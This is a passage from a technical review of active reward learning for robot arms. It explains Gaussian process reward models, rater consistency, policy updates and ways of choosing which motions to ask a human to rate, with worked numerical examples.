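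The other aids probably inflate the results too. The annotations help the rater keep to one standard, and the segment means lead to ratings that the model can fit more easily. Olsthoorn and the Darmstadt group also had authors do the rating, and an author knows how the algorithm will respond to a grade. A newcomer might not think to use the "spike", an extreme score for one lucky attempt. Wilde and colleagues recruited outside participants but had them write down their preferences first to encourage consistent answers.

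Daniel and colleagues compared a human expert with their programmed one on the reaching task, and learning went similarly with both. The programmed expert's errors had a standard deviation of 20 points, equivalent to misjudging the distance to the target by 0.2 units. This suggests that such a programmed expert is a fair substitute for an author giving ratings at a screen. The group left the question of how well non-experts would do to future work.

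The graphs also had a drawback. When Olsthoorn added the variances to the features, the results improved with the programmed expert but not with the human one. He found the motions harder to rate because he now had to reward a path for being flat as well as for being close to the plane. The true return penalizes a perfectly flat path that is five centimetres too high as much as a path that is centred on the plane but wobbles around it with a standard deviation of five centimetres. The flat path also scores higher than one that is just as far off on average and wobbles too. Olsthoorn writes that rewarding a flat path at the wrong height felt counterintuitive. He suggests adding plots that show the variance, though this would make the rater's judgement depend even more on the features.

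### Shifting standards, fatigue and the screen

The programmed experts make only random errors, which average out as ratings accumulate. Human experts can make systematic errors, which more ratings do not correct.

A rater's standards may rise as the robot improves. Early on, when most attempts miss by 20 cm, a 10 cm miss might get a rating of 6. Later, when most miss by 3 cm, a 6 cm miss might get a 4. The ratings used to train the reward model then favour the worse motion. Because the motions and the standards change over the same period, the model can easily fit the drift as if it were a real preference. The clearest check is to show the expert an early motion again near the end and see whether its rating has dropped. Neither algorithm does this, because both save questions by skipping any motion the expert has already rated.

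Yang and colleagues may have seen such a shift. In their language condition, the participants' average rating of the robot's best motion fell between the fifth and the tenth question, even though the robot had more feedback to learn from. They suggest that the drop was due to chance, since there were only ten participants, or that people rated more leniently at the start. Repeating motions could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

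A tired rater becomes less careful rather than stricter, so the grades for repeated motions should become more scattered late in a session, without the average changing much. The rater might also answer faster and favour a few values. Olsthoorn's longest human trial took 59 ratings, which is probably short enough to keep fatigue mild.

A rater may also judge what the screen shows instead of the task. With Olsthoorn's window, an experimenter could test this by showing the rater two motions with the same segment means but different positions at the set moment, such as the constant and rising paths described earlier. Equal grades would mean the rater is going by the means. Testing whether graphs or video change people's judgement requires ratings of the same motions in different forms. *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025) has a suitable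 design, in which people watch a real arm in one condition and video in another. In the live condition, ten people each made 12 comparisons in random order, which keeps order and fatigue from favouring one motion.

### How consistently people rate motions

Recent studies suggest that how consistently experts rate depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), ten experts gave scores from 1 to 10 to videos of robots handling objects. They shared a rubric covering success, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency, and they knew whether each attempt had succeeded. A single expert's scores had a reliability of 0.88, meaning that roughly 88% of the variation came from differences between the motions and the rest came from the raters. The average of all ten experts' scores had a reliability of 0.99. Each expert's ranking also correlated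 closely (0.91) with the ranking of the other nine.

People differed widely in how they used the scale when the question was vaguer and had no comparable rubric. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 participants rated how human-like a robot's handwriting motions were, on a scale converted to 0–100. The participants' personal averages ranged from 50 to 96, while the averages for the 52 letter forms ranged only from 57 to 84. A rating could depend more on who gave it than on which letter the robot wrote. This does little harm with a single rater, because the policy update depends only on relative differences, but anyone who pools ratings from several people would first have to correct for the differences between raters.

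Agreement is highest on plain facts. *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of endoscopic robots, reports that the video raters' judgments of success or failure matched the live record in all 546 scored trials. Three raters also timed the successful attempts, with reliabilities of 0.994 and 0.956 in two sets of trials. People can evidently time a visible event well from video. A via-point is harder to time because nothing visible happens when the hand should cross it.

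All these figures measure agreement between people, but active reward learning usually depends on one person rating consistently. *StrideWorld* (2026) measured this consistency for generated videos by having raters repeat some judgements. Their answers matched in 81 of 82 repeats in one part of the study and in 95 of 100 in another. The raters chose from a few fixed answers, though, and grades on a fine scale would surely match less often.

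Liu and colleagues' reliability of 0.88 is also probably too high for the later stages of learning. Over a third of the attempts in their annotated set were failures, and reliability is higher when the motions differ a lot. If the raters' errors stayed the same size while the spread in true quality halved, the reliability would fall from 0.88 to about 0.65. A robot that is learning well produces increasingly similar motions, so the rater has to make the hardest distinctions at the end, when the policy can't improve further without them.

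## Inferring the goal and its timing from ratings

The robot has to infer both a via-point and when to reach it from a few dozen imprecise ratings. Olsthoorn fits these ratings with a Gaussian process, which maps features to returns. The model has no setting for the via-point or its timing, so both appear only in the shape of the fitted function.

### Gaussian process regression

The model treats each rating as an unknown function of the features plus an error:

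R = f(φ) + ε

Here φ is the list of features of the rated motion, and ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Ordinary regression assumes a formula for f, such as a quadratic, and estimates its coefficients. A Gaussian process only needs an assumption about how strongly the values of f for any two motions are correlated. It treats the return of every possible motion as a random variable and assumes that the returns of any finite set of motions have a joint Gaussian distribution. If the returns of two motions are strongly correlated, a rating of one motion is evidence about the other's return.

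A formula called the kernel sets these correlations. Olsthoorn and Daniel and colleagues both use the squared exponential kernel, which for a single feature is

k(φ, φ′) = s² exp(−(φ − φ′)² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance s² sets how widely returns vary overall. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far the feature has to move before the return can change much. The returns of two motions one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three length scales.

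Before any ratings come in, every motion has the same expected return, the prior mean, which both groups set to zero. To see what the ratings add, imagine drawing a great many random functions from this starting assumption and throwing away those that disagree with the ratings. The average of the remaining functions is the prediction, and their spread is its uncertainty. This picture comes from *Regression*, a textbook chapter on Gaussian processes, which also points out that it would be a very inefficient way to compute anything. Fortunately, the Gaussian assumption gives the answer directly. Let r be the list of ratings, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of rated motions, and k* the list of kernel values between a new motion φ* and each rated one. Then the predicted return μ and its variance v are

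μ(φ*) = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ r

v(φ*) = k(φ*, φ*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

where I is the identity matrix, so that σ²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K. The prediction is a weighted sum of the ratings. The variance does not contain r at all. For a given kernel and noise level, it depends on which motions the person rated and not on the grades. (Daniel and colleagues add the noise variance to v, because they predict the next rating and not just the return behind it.)

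### Why an untried motion can look best

Suppose the only feature is the hand's mean x position in the relevant segment. The length scale is 0.1 m, the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. The person has rated two motions, giving −1 to the one at 0.30 m and +1 to the one at 0.40 m.

The kernel value between the two is exp(−½) = 0.6065, so K + σ²I has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.6065 elsewhere. Multiplying its inverse by the ratings gives weights of −2.026 and +2.026, and the prediction anywhere is

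μ(φ) = 2.026 [k(φ, 0.40) − k(φ, 0.30)]

At 0.40 m, the predicted rating is 2.026 × (1 − 0.6065), or about 0.80. This is below the actual rating of +1 because the model treats part of that rating as noise. At 0.50 m, which has no rating, the prediction is 2.026 × (0.6065 − 0.1353), or about 0.95.

So the model predicts a higher return for the untried place than for the best motion recorded. Each rating adds a bump to the function, an upward one at 0.40 m and a downward one at 0.30 m. As the hand moves from 0.40 to 0.50 m, away from both, the upward contribution drops from 2.03 to 1.23, but the downward one shrinks more, from 1.23 to 0.27. The ratings improved as the hand moved right, and a smooth function keeps rising for a while before it falls. The prediction peaks at about 0.45 m and is back down to 0.25 by 0.60 m.

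The prediction that 0.50 m is better than 0.40 m is uncertain. The standard deviation is about 0.78 at 0.50 m and 0.29 at 0.40 m, and the joint distribution gives only a 58% chance that 0.50 m is better. If the via-point is at 0.40 m, one more rating, a −1 at 0.50 m, would move the peak back to 0.40 m, with a predicted return of 0.61. Without that rating, a policy that follows the predictions would overshoot the via-point.

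### Choosing the length scale and the noise

The example simply assumed values for ℓ, s² and σ². In practice nobody knows them, and both groups fit them to the ratings by maximizing the marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the ratings the person actually gave, averaged over all the functions that the kernel allows. Its logarithm is

log p(r) = −½ rᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹ r − ½ log |K + σ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

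for n ratings. The first term measures how well the model fits them. On its own it would be useless, because, as Olsthoorn explains, one could always improve it by assuming so much noise that any ratings would fit. The second term penalizes that, and the third is a constant. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, describes the result as an automatic Occam's razor that avoids overfitting. Olsthoorn's algorithm repeats the fit after every new rating, using gradient ascent.

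With several features, each one gets its own length scale:

k(φ, φ′) = s² exp(−½ Σᵢ (φᵢ − φᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²)

This technique, called automatic relevance determination, lets the model separate the features that matter from those that don't. Daniel and colleagues say they use it too, although the kernel they print has only one length scale.

### How the time and the place emerge

Suppose two motions have the same mean positions in every segment except the last, where they differ by 0.20 m. If the length scale for that input is 0.1 m, the difference multiplies their correlation by 0.14, so a rating of one provides little information about the other. If the length scale is 2 m, the factor is 0.995, and the rating applies almost fully to both. An input with a very long length scale therefore has almost no effect on the predicted rating. When both inputs of a segment have long length scales, the motion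 during those two seconds hardly matters to the prediction. The task takes place in the segment that keeps its short length scales.

The height of the function within that segment gives the position. Olsthoorn could plot this for the version with a separate model for each segment, because each model has only two inputs when he leaves out the variances. In the second segment, the surface over x and y rises to a single peak at the via-point. When he added the via-plane, the surface for the last segment became a ridge along the plane. Such a ridge needs a short length scale across the plane and a long one along it, so the length scales can also indicate which coordinate matters.

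An input's relevance depends on how much the predicted return changes over the range of positions the hand visits, and the length scale only partly determines that. A long length scale can mean that an input is irrelevant, but together with a large signal variance it can also describe a return that rises steadily over the whole range. Early in learning, all the rollouts may lie on one side of the via-point, so that ratings rise steadily as the hand gets closer to it. The input that matters most could then get a long length scale.

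The kernel also affects how sharply the modeled return can peak at the goal. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that this choice "determines almost all the generalization properties" of a Gaussian process. Olsthoorn picked the squared exponential because he had no prior knowledge of the return and did not want to rule much out. But functions drawn from this kernel are smooth everywhere, while the true return for the via-point is the negative of the distance to the goal, which has a sharp peak there that the model has to round off. Olsthoorn's own ratings may have partly compensated for this, since the models fitted to them had much steeper slopes around the goal than those fitted to programmed ratings, even allowing for the different scale.

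### One Gaussian process or one for each segment

Olsthoorn's two designs find the timing in different ways. With a single Gaussian process, whole-motion ratings go in and the length scales have to separate the segments. With one process per segment, the person grades segments, and the timing appears in which of the four functions is not flat. The predicted return of a motion is then the sum

R(τ) = f₁(φ⁽¹⁾) + f₂(φ⁽²⁾) + f₃(φ⁽³⁾) + f₄(φ⁽⁴⁾)

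where φ⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the features of segment i.

| | Single process | One process per segment |
|---|---|---|
| What the person grades | Whole motions | Segments |
| Inputs, means only | 8 | 2 for each process |
| Inputs with variances | 16 | 4 for each process |
| Kernel and noise values to fit, means only | 10 | 4 for each process |
| The same with variances | 18 | 6 for each process |
| Initial ratings | 8 | 8 for each process |

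With one objective, the single process loses little, provided it finds the right length scales. It works less well with two. Suppose two motions pass through the second segment in the same way, but their mean positions in the last segment are 0.30 m apart. Both segments matter, so both have short length scales, say 0.1 m. The kernel multiplies the similarities together, so the correlation between the motions drops to 0.01. The person's opinion of how the first motion passed the via-point then barely helps predict the second motion's return. With separate processes, the grade for the second segment carries over in full, because the last segment is not an input to the second segment's process.

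The price of this efficiency is that the sum cannot represent goals that link segments, such as the two matching heights in the earlier example. The kernel shows where the limit comes from. A sum of independent Gaussian processes is itself a Gaussian process, and its kernel is the sum of theirs:

k(φ, φ′) = k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + k₄

Each term involves one segment, so no rating can give the model a preference for a combination.

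*Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, a set of lecture slides by Williams (2006), gives a kernel that adds terms for pairs of inputs to the terms for single inputs. As a middle course, a designer could apply this kernel to segments, with a term for each pair of neighbours. The person would then have to rate whole motions, or at least pairs of segments, because ratings of single segments contain no information about combinations. A purely additive kernel could also learn from whole-motion ratings. Olsthoorn's two designs differ in both the form of the model and the kind of rating, so comparing them cannot show which difference affected the results. His tasks also do not put the additive model at a disadvantage, because the point and the plane lie in different segments and neither depends on the other.

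### Learning the function from comparisons

A Gaussian process can also learn from choices between two motions. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, keep the kernel and replace the model of the rater. They assume that the person chooses motion A over motion B with probability

P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the motions are equally good, the choice is a coin toss. If A is better by σ, the person picks it 76% of the time, and if A is better by 3σ, 98% of the time.

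The exact formulas for μ and v no longer hold with this likelihood, so the group uses the Laplace approximation. It finds the most probable returns for the motions in the data and fits a Gaussian around them, with a width that depends on how sharply the probability falls off. Another method, expectation propagation, is more accurate but slower.

Suppose the person in the earlier example had only said that 0.40 m was better than 0.30 m. With the same kernel and noise, the most probable return is 0.24 at 0.40 m and 0.28 at 0.50 m. The curve has the same shape as before and peaks at the same unrated value, but it is only about three tenths as high. The comparison shows only the direction of improvement, so the estimated size depends on the starting assumptions.

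Comparisons also cannot determine the overall level of the returns, because adding a constant to f leaves every difference, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues set the level by fixing the return of one arbitrary feature vector at zero and adjusting the kernel to match.

Their experiment with people resembles the problem of a hidden via-point. A robot arm played a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, and each of ten participants gave every target a different score from 2 to 9. The robot knew neither the scores nor where the targets were, and its only features were the speed and angle of the shot. Bıyık and colleagues trained three models for each participant, with 15 comparisons each, and tested them on five more. The averages are below. The last column shows how participants rated each model's best shot on a scale from 1 to 9.

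| Model | Choice of questions | Correct predictions | Score for the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Most informative | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum | Most informative | 62% | 3.4 |

The weighted sum scored low because it cannot peak at a target in the middle of the range. The Gaussian process can, and it found good shots after only 15 answers. The prediction figures are less certain because they come from fifty test answers in total, and the participants' inconsistency limits how high they could go.

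The more flexible model, the Gaussian process, apparently has little disadvantage when the task doesn't need its flexibility. In two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot that hits a falling capsule into a basket, the group gave a programmed rater either a linear or a quadratic reward. The Gaussian process learned the quadratic rewards better than the weighted sum did. The weighted sum learned the linear rewards faster, but the Gaussian process reached the same accuracy.

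This is good evidence that a Gaussian process can find an unknown place from comparisons, but it does not show that one can find an unknown moment, because a golf shot has no via-time and the features had no time segments. The models also had two to four inputs. Bıyık and colleagues assume a small number for computational reasons, but Olsthoorn's single process needs eight or sixteen.

A designer can combine several kinds of answer. *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences* (2021) supplements comparisons with a label of "very bad", "neutral" or "very good" for each walk. It uses only three labels because the researchers expected them to be noisy. The toolbox *POLAR* (2022) also accepts a user's suggestions for a better action. Each kind of answer needs its own formula for the person's errors, but they all help estimate the same function.

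### Length scales from a handful of ratings

Relevance determination works only if the fitted length scales are about right, and with only a few ratings they can be far off. The example with two ratings is an extreme case. Suppose ℓ is chosen by maximizing the marginal likelihood, with the signal variance fixed at 1 and the noise variance at 0.1. For ratings of −1 and +1, a shorter length scale always gives a higher likelihood. A length scale of 2 cm makes these ratings about two and a half times as probable as the 10 cm assumed earlier, but the model then predicts zero at 0.50 m, as if it had learned nothing about the area. If the −1 had been a +1, a longer length scale would always give a higher likelihood, and the fitted model would treat the position as irrelevant.

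Two ratings are too few to fit a length scale. Olsthoorn's single process starts with eight, which is still few for the ten values it has to fit, or eighteen if the features include variances. Rasmussen's automatic Occam's razor compares settings by how probable they make the data, but with so few ratings, very different settings can make the data almost equally probable. This is less of a problem for the separate processes, which each have four values to fit from eight ratings.

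Noise adds to the difficulty because scattered grades may come from a careless rater judging a smooth function or a careful rater judging a bumpy one. Williams shows that the marginal likelihood can have several peaks for the same data, each corresponding to a different interpretation, and gradient ascent may stop at any of them. A second rating of the same motion would help to tell these two kinds of rater apart, but the algorithms never collect one.

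Olsthoorn's derivation treats all values of the length scales and the noise as equally likely beforehand. Williams mentions that one could instead put a prior on these values or average over many plausible settings. A prior need not reveal the task, since anyone who knows the size of the arm can rule out a length scale of a millimetre without knowing where the via-point is.

### Several goals that fit the same ratings

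Even with the right length scales, the ratings may be compatible with more than one goal. The motion controller produces smooth paths, so a rollout that runs further right in the second segment will often run further right in the third. If every rated motion follows this pattern, it is impossible to tell from the ratings which of the two segments matters. The model may rely on the wrong one and still predict all the ratings correctly. This error can be detected only when the policy starts to produce motions that differ in only one of the two segments.

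Different combinations of place and time within a segment can also explain the same ratings. Suppose all the rollouts move right at 0.1 m/s between two and four seconds, and those with a mean x position of 0.35 m get the best ratings. These best-rated rollouts pass 0.30 m at 2.5 seconds, 0.35 m at 3 seconds and 0.40 m at 3.5 seconds, and a via-point at any of these places and times would explain the ratings equally well. The fitted function peaks at the average position of well-rated motions, which is the via-point only if the hand lingers there or passes it around the middle of the segment.

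Which explanation is true may not matter for the robot, because a policy that keeps the same speed and reaches the right mean will cross the point on time under any of them. But it matters for reusing what the robot has learned, for instance in a faster motion. At 0.2 m/s, the mean position would have to be 0.40, 0.35 or 0.30 m under the three explanations, respectively.

For Olsthoorn, success means that the reward model captures the expert's intention as well as producing a good policy. He created the programmed expert because nobody can measure a human rater's true intention. After each round he compares the predicted return with the true one, but only for the motion that the current policy produces without noise. Agreement shows only that the model is accurate around that motion. A model that had learned the wrong place and time among the three above could pass the same test.

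### When zero is a perfect score

The last difficulty follows from the equations rather than from an experiment. For a motion far from every rated one, the entries of k* are close to zero, so the predicted return is close to the prior mean, which is zero. Before noise, the ratings of Olsthoorn's programmed expert are never above zero, and zero is a perfect score. On this scale, a motion unlike anything rated so far therefore gets about the same prediction as a perfect one.

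If the person in the earlier example subtracts two points from both ratings, the predictions change even though her opinion of the motions stays the same.

| Mean position | Prediction from −1 and +1 | Prediction from −3 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 m, unrated | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 0.30 m, rated | −0.80 | −2.68 |
| 0.40 m, rated | 0.80 | −1.09 |
| 0.50 m, unrated | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 m, unrated | 0.25 | 0.08 |

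With the lower ratings, a position of 0.00 m looks better than 0.40 m, even though it lies 30 cm beyond the worse of the two rated motions. Refitting the kernel could reduce this effect, since a longer length scale would extend the influence of the low ratings. The longer length scale would also make position look less relevant.

Olsthoorn sets the prior mean to zero because he has no reason to think any particular function more likely. His equations and pseudo-code then use the ratings without subtracting their average. He writes that raters may use whatever scale they like. This is true if the ratings are all multiplied by a constant, because the signal variance and the noise can grow with them, but adding a constant changes the gap between rated and unrated motions. He also argues that predicted returns need not match true returns, because only relative differences between rollouts affect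 the policy. That argument would apply to an error common to all rollouts, but the error from the zero mean is larger for unfamiliar motions.

One of his observations fits the effect. On the task with two objectives, the single process tended to overestimate returns and needed severe correction during learning, while the separate processes were much more stable. Eight inputs leave far more of the input space unrated than two do. But badly fitted length scales could also produce overestimates, and the thesis does not separate the two causes.

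The effect reverses when the ratings are positive. In Olsthoorn's charts, his own ratings are mostly above zero, so unfamiliar motions looked poor in those trials. The same holds for the reaching task of Daniel and colleagues, where a programmed rating of zero meant a miss of ten units. The prior mean encouraged exploration in Olsthoorn's programmed trials but discouraged it in those he rated himself, which complicates any comparison between them.

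Some optimism about unfamiliar motions can be useful, because the robot then tries them and a rating corrects the prediction. It does harm when the policy shifts towards such motions and the algorithm doesn't request ratings of them. A simple remedy is to subtract the average rating before each fit and add it back afterwards. The predictions in the two columns would then differ by exactly two points everywhere, so the motions would keep their order. Comparisons avoid most of the problem, because each answer raises one motion's score and lowers the other's with equal weight, which leaves unfamiliar motions somewhere in between.

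## Updating the robot's behaviour and choosing what to ask

After the reward model predicts the returns of a batch, a separate rule uses them to compute new policy parameters. This rule also matters for choosing what to ask, because a rating is only worth the person's time if it changes what the robot does next.

### Movement primitives and the softmax update

The robot's motion controller, the dynamic movement primitive, moves the hand as if a damped spring were pulling it towards the end position g. In simplified form, the acceleration of one coordinate x is

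ẍ = K(g − x) − Dẋ + s Σ θᵢψᵢ(s)

where K is the stiffness of the spring and D the damping. The phase s acts as a clock that decays from one towards zero during the motion. Each ψᵢ is a bump centred on a different value of s, so θᵢ pushes the hand mainly during one part of the motion. As s approaches zero the pushes fade, leaving only the pull towards g. The robot has to find values of θ that bend the path in the right place at the right moment.

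Olsthoorn searches for them with black-box policy improvement, a method that needs only one return per rollout. Rollout k uses the parameters θ + εₖ, where εₖ is its random noise. If Rₖ is its predicted return, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest in the batch, the rollout's weight is

Pₖ = exp(h uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(h uⱼ), with uₖ = (Rₖ − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

This formula is a softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to one. The policy then moves by the weighted average of the noise:

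θ ← θ + Σ Pₖεₖ

The constant h sets how strongly the weights favour the best rollout, and Olsthoorn uses h = 10. Suppose three rollouts have predicted returns of −0.08, −0.04 and 0. Their values of u are 0, 0.5 and 1, the exponentials are 1, 148 and 22,026, and the weights are about 0.00005, 0.007 and 0.993. If the noise on one parameter was −8, +3 and +12, that parameter moves by 11.9, so the weighted average is close to the best rollout's noise. With h = 1, the weights would be 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, and the parameter would move by 5.5.

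Because the formula divides by the range, returns of −0.0008, −0.0004 and 0 would give the same weights. This lets learning continue when all the rollouts are good. But the policy still moves almost all the way to the rollout with the highest predicted return, even when the differences between rollouts are smaller than the reward model's errors. Reducing the noise limits the harm. Olsthoorn starts with a variance of 100 and multiplies it by 0.95 after each batch, down to what appears to be a floor of a tenth of the starting value. At five rollouts per batch, reaching that floor takes about 225 of his maximum of 250 rollouts. He also carries five earlier rollouts with high returns into the next update, which saves rollouts but means that a motion the model overrates can distort the policy again.

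Daniel and colleagues use relative entropy policy search, which also weights rollouts exponentially but limits how much the new policy can differ from the one that generated the rollouts, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This limit determines how sharply the weights favour the best rollouts. It also keeps the policy close to motions like those the person has rated, where the reward model is most reliable.

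### Why the robot can only ask about motions it has made

Most acquisition functions come from Bayesian optimization, which searches for the maximum of an unknown function by choosing where to evaluate it next. In active reward learning, the inputs to that function are features of a motion, which the robot cannot set directly. For example, the most useful rating for the model might be of a motion whose mean position is 0.45 m in the second segment and 0.20 m in the third. But the parameters that would produce those means are unknown, and the motion may be physically impossible. Daniel and colleagues argue that learning how parameters lead to outcomes would usually take far too many rollouts to be practical, so their algorithm chooses among motions that the robot has already made.

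This argument is strong for grasping, where the forces depend on how the fingers meet the object, but weaker for Olsthoorn's arm, whose policy outputs a desired path that the hand follows fairly closely. An algorithm could estimate the segment means of such a path before running it, but Olsthoorn treats the arm and its controller as a black box and chooses rollouts to be rated from the latest batch. The random noise therefore determines which motions can be rated. If no rollout passes near the via-point, no acquisition function can select one there.

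### Scoring a motion by its predicted return

The three standard acquisition functions use the reward model's predicted return μ and its standard deviation σ. Two of them also use f*, the return of the best motion rated so far. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and ρ for its density, they are

Probability of improvement: PI = Φ(z), with z = (μ − f* − ξ)/σ

Expected improvement: EI = (μ − f* − ξ)Φ(z) + σρ(z)

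Upper confidence bound: UCB = μ + cσ

PI is the chance that a motion beats the best one by at least the margin ξ. EI also accounts for the size of the gain, so a motion with a small chance of a large gain can score higher than one with a likely but tiny gain. UCB is an optimistic estimate of the return, and c sets how optimistic it is.

The earlier example, with ratings of −1 at 0.30 m and +1 at 0.40 m, shows how they differ. Suppose the next batch contains motions with mean positions of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 m. In the table, ξ is 0, f* is the model's prediction of 0.80 at 0.40 m, and c is 3.2.

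| Mean position | Predicted return | Standard deviation | PI | EI | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 2.77 |
| 0.50 m | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 3.49 |
| 0.60 m | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 3.45 |

PI clearly favours the safe choice at 0.45 m, EI is nearly indifferent between the first two, and UCB favours 0.50 m. UCB even scores the motion at 0.60 m almost as high, despite its poor predicted return. The value of c comes from a formula that Daniel and colleagues adopt:

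c = √(2 log(n^(d/2+2) π²/3δ))

for n ratings, d features and a constant δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1, this gives 3.2 for two ratings of one feature but 6.5 for fifty ratings of five features. At that level, UCB mostly picks the motions that the model knows least about.

A fourth method, GP-Hedge, keeps a running score for each of the three functions and picks one at random each time. Functions whose earlier choices had high predicted returns are more likely to be picked.

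None of these scores says when a rating is no longer worth requesting. Daniel and colleagues therefore add an uncertainty threshold. The robot asks about the top-scoring motion only if

σ/√β > λ

where β is the variance of the person's rating errors and σ, in this formula, includes those errors. If v is the model's variance without the rating errors, a threshold of λ = 1.3 requires v to exceed 0.69β, and λ = 1.5 requires it to exceed 1.25β. In the example, β is 0.1. A new motion with a mean close to 0.40 m, where the person has already rated one, has a ratio of 1.37. The robot would ask about it at λ = 1.3 but not at 1.5.

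### Expected policy divergence

A motion can have an uncertain return without that uncertainty mattering to the robot. If it is almost certainly the worst in the batch, a precise rating won't change the policy. Expected policy divergence (EPD), which Daniel and colleagues introduced and Olsthoorn adopted, scores each rollout by how much its rating is likely to change the next policy update:

1. Predict the return of every rollout in the batch, and compute the weights γ that the policy update would give them.
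2. Pick one rollout and imagine that the person rates it one standard deviation above its predicted return.
3. Add the imaginary rating to the data, refit the reward model and predict all the returns again.
4. Compute the new weights γ*.
5. Measure the divergence between the two sets of weights, Σ γ* log(γ*/γ).
6. Repeat with an imaginary rating one standard deviation below the prediction, and average the two divergences.

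The robot does not need to try a rating equal to the prediction, because that rating would leave the predicted returns unchanged. It requests a rating for the rollout with the highest average if that average reaches a preset threshold.

Take the three returns from before, −0.08, −0.04 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.03. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that an imaginary rating replaces the prediction for its own rollout and leaves the others alone. Raising the middle return to −0.01 changes the weights of the middle and best rollouts from 0.007 and 0.993 to about 0.22 and 0.78. The divergence is

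0.22 log(0.22/0.007) + 0.78 log(0.78/0.993) ≈ 0.59

using unrounded weights and natural logarithms. Lowering the middle return to −0.07 changes almost nothing, because that rollout had hardly any weight to lose.

| Predicted return | Divergence if 0.03 higher | Divergence if 0.03 lower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| −0.04 | 0.59 | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

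EPD selects the middle rollout. PI, EI and UCB would all select the best one, because the three rollouts are equally uncertain and these scores rise with the predicted return. But the policy depends more on whether the middle rollout is nearly as good as the best one than on whether the best one is even better than predicted.

In a real refit, the prediction moves only part of the way towards the imaginary rating, because the model allows for rating errors. The predictions for similar motions move too. Daniel and colleagues also suggest subtracting the typical rating error from the standard deviation in steps 2 and 6, so that a careless rater doesn't make every question look important.

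Strictly, EPD should compare the two policies, but that calculation can become unstable with more than about twenty parameters, so it compares the weights instead. However, if two rollouts happened to use nearly the same noise, moving weight from one to the other produces a large divergence but leaves the policy almost unchanged.

Olsthoorn's update rule may also make it harder for EPD to stop asking for ratings. The weights depend only on relative differences, so if the returns were ten times closer together and the standard deviation ten times smaller, the scores would be the same as in the table. The scores fall only if the model's uncertainty shrinks faster than the differences between rollouts. Late in learning the rollouts are very similar, so reducing the uncertainty enough could take many ratings.

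### Asking about a single segment

When the person grades segments, the algorithm has to choose a segment as well as a rollout. A batch of five rollouts with four segments each gives twenty possible questions. Olsthoorn scores each question with the same procedure, but adds the imaginary rating only to the Gaussian process for that segment. The algorithm then sums the predictions for all four segments to get the new returns, and uses these to compute the weights and the divergence.

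This steers questions towards segments that could still change the ranking. In the example, an uncertainty of 0.03 about one segment of the middle rollout gives a score of 0.30, while an uncertainty of 0.001 about another segment gives about 0.00005. Once the model predicts with high confidence that a segment doesn't matter, the robot stops asking about it, which is how the method should need fewer ratings when the timing is unknown. Every segment's model still needs its initial ratings.

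Unequal rating scales distort the choice of questions as well. The robot will ask mostly about the segment with the widest scale, even if the person cares equally about all of them. Olsthoorn found that the extra calculations require negligible computation compared with simulating the arm.

### The simulated five-link arm

Daniel and colleagues compared these ways of choosing questions on their simulated reaching task with the five-joint arm. They ran each setting ten times, with the programmed expert supplying the ratings. For comparison, they also ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a rating for every rollout.

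The acquisition functions reached similar final performance but needed considerably different numbers of ratings. UCB needed by far the most, as its large c would suggest. PI needed the fewest but reached the lowest final performance, which the group attributes to its greediness. They still chose PI as the baseline for later experiments because they wanted to reduce the number of ratings the expert had to give.

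Performance was stable up to a threshold of λ = 1.3 and started to degrade at 2, and changing λ by an order of magnitude made learning fail. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 was a useful compromise, as it cut the number of ratings by about half with only a moderate effect on performance. The group describes tuning λ as straightforward, which was true here because a programmed expert could repeat the task with different thresholds. A person teaching a new task would have to guess λ, and a guess of 5 or 10 would be too high.

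The robot also needed considerably fewer ratings when it stopped as soon as the top-scoring motion was one the expert had already rated, instead of moving on to the next best. Its final performance was equally good.

The comparison of EPD with PI used thresholds that gave similar performance, 0.02 for EPD and λ = 1.1 for PI. EPD needed fewer ratings. It requested more of them early on and stopped at around 400 rollouts, when the policy had settled. With PI, the robot kept asking after that point, because PI does not depend on the policy and continued to refine a reward model that was already good enough.

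The group then removed two restrictions from both methods, the early stop just described and a rule that only motions from the latest batch could be rated. PI then needed almost twice as many ratings, although it reached its best performance sooner, while EPD needed about as many as before. According to the charts, λ was 1.5 in this trial and 1.1 in the earlier one. A higher threshold should reduce the number of ratings, so the restrictions probably save PI more ratings than this comparison suggests.

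EPD also worked with other choices of imaginary ratings. It needed about as few real ratings with only the pessimistic one as with both, but more with only the optimistic one. Drawing ten imaginary ratings at random also worked well but took more computing.

The direct method described earlier, which predicts the return from the controller's 100 parameters, uses Bayesian optimization to choose the parameters themselves, so it isn't limited to motions the robot has already made. But it needs a rating for every attempt, and it did worse than the version with features even though both used PI to choose the questions. Having a small set of inputs apparently helped more than being free to ask about any motion.

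### The simulated pendulum

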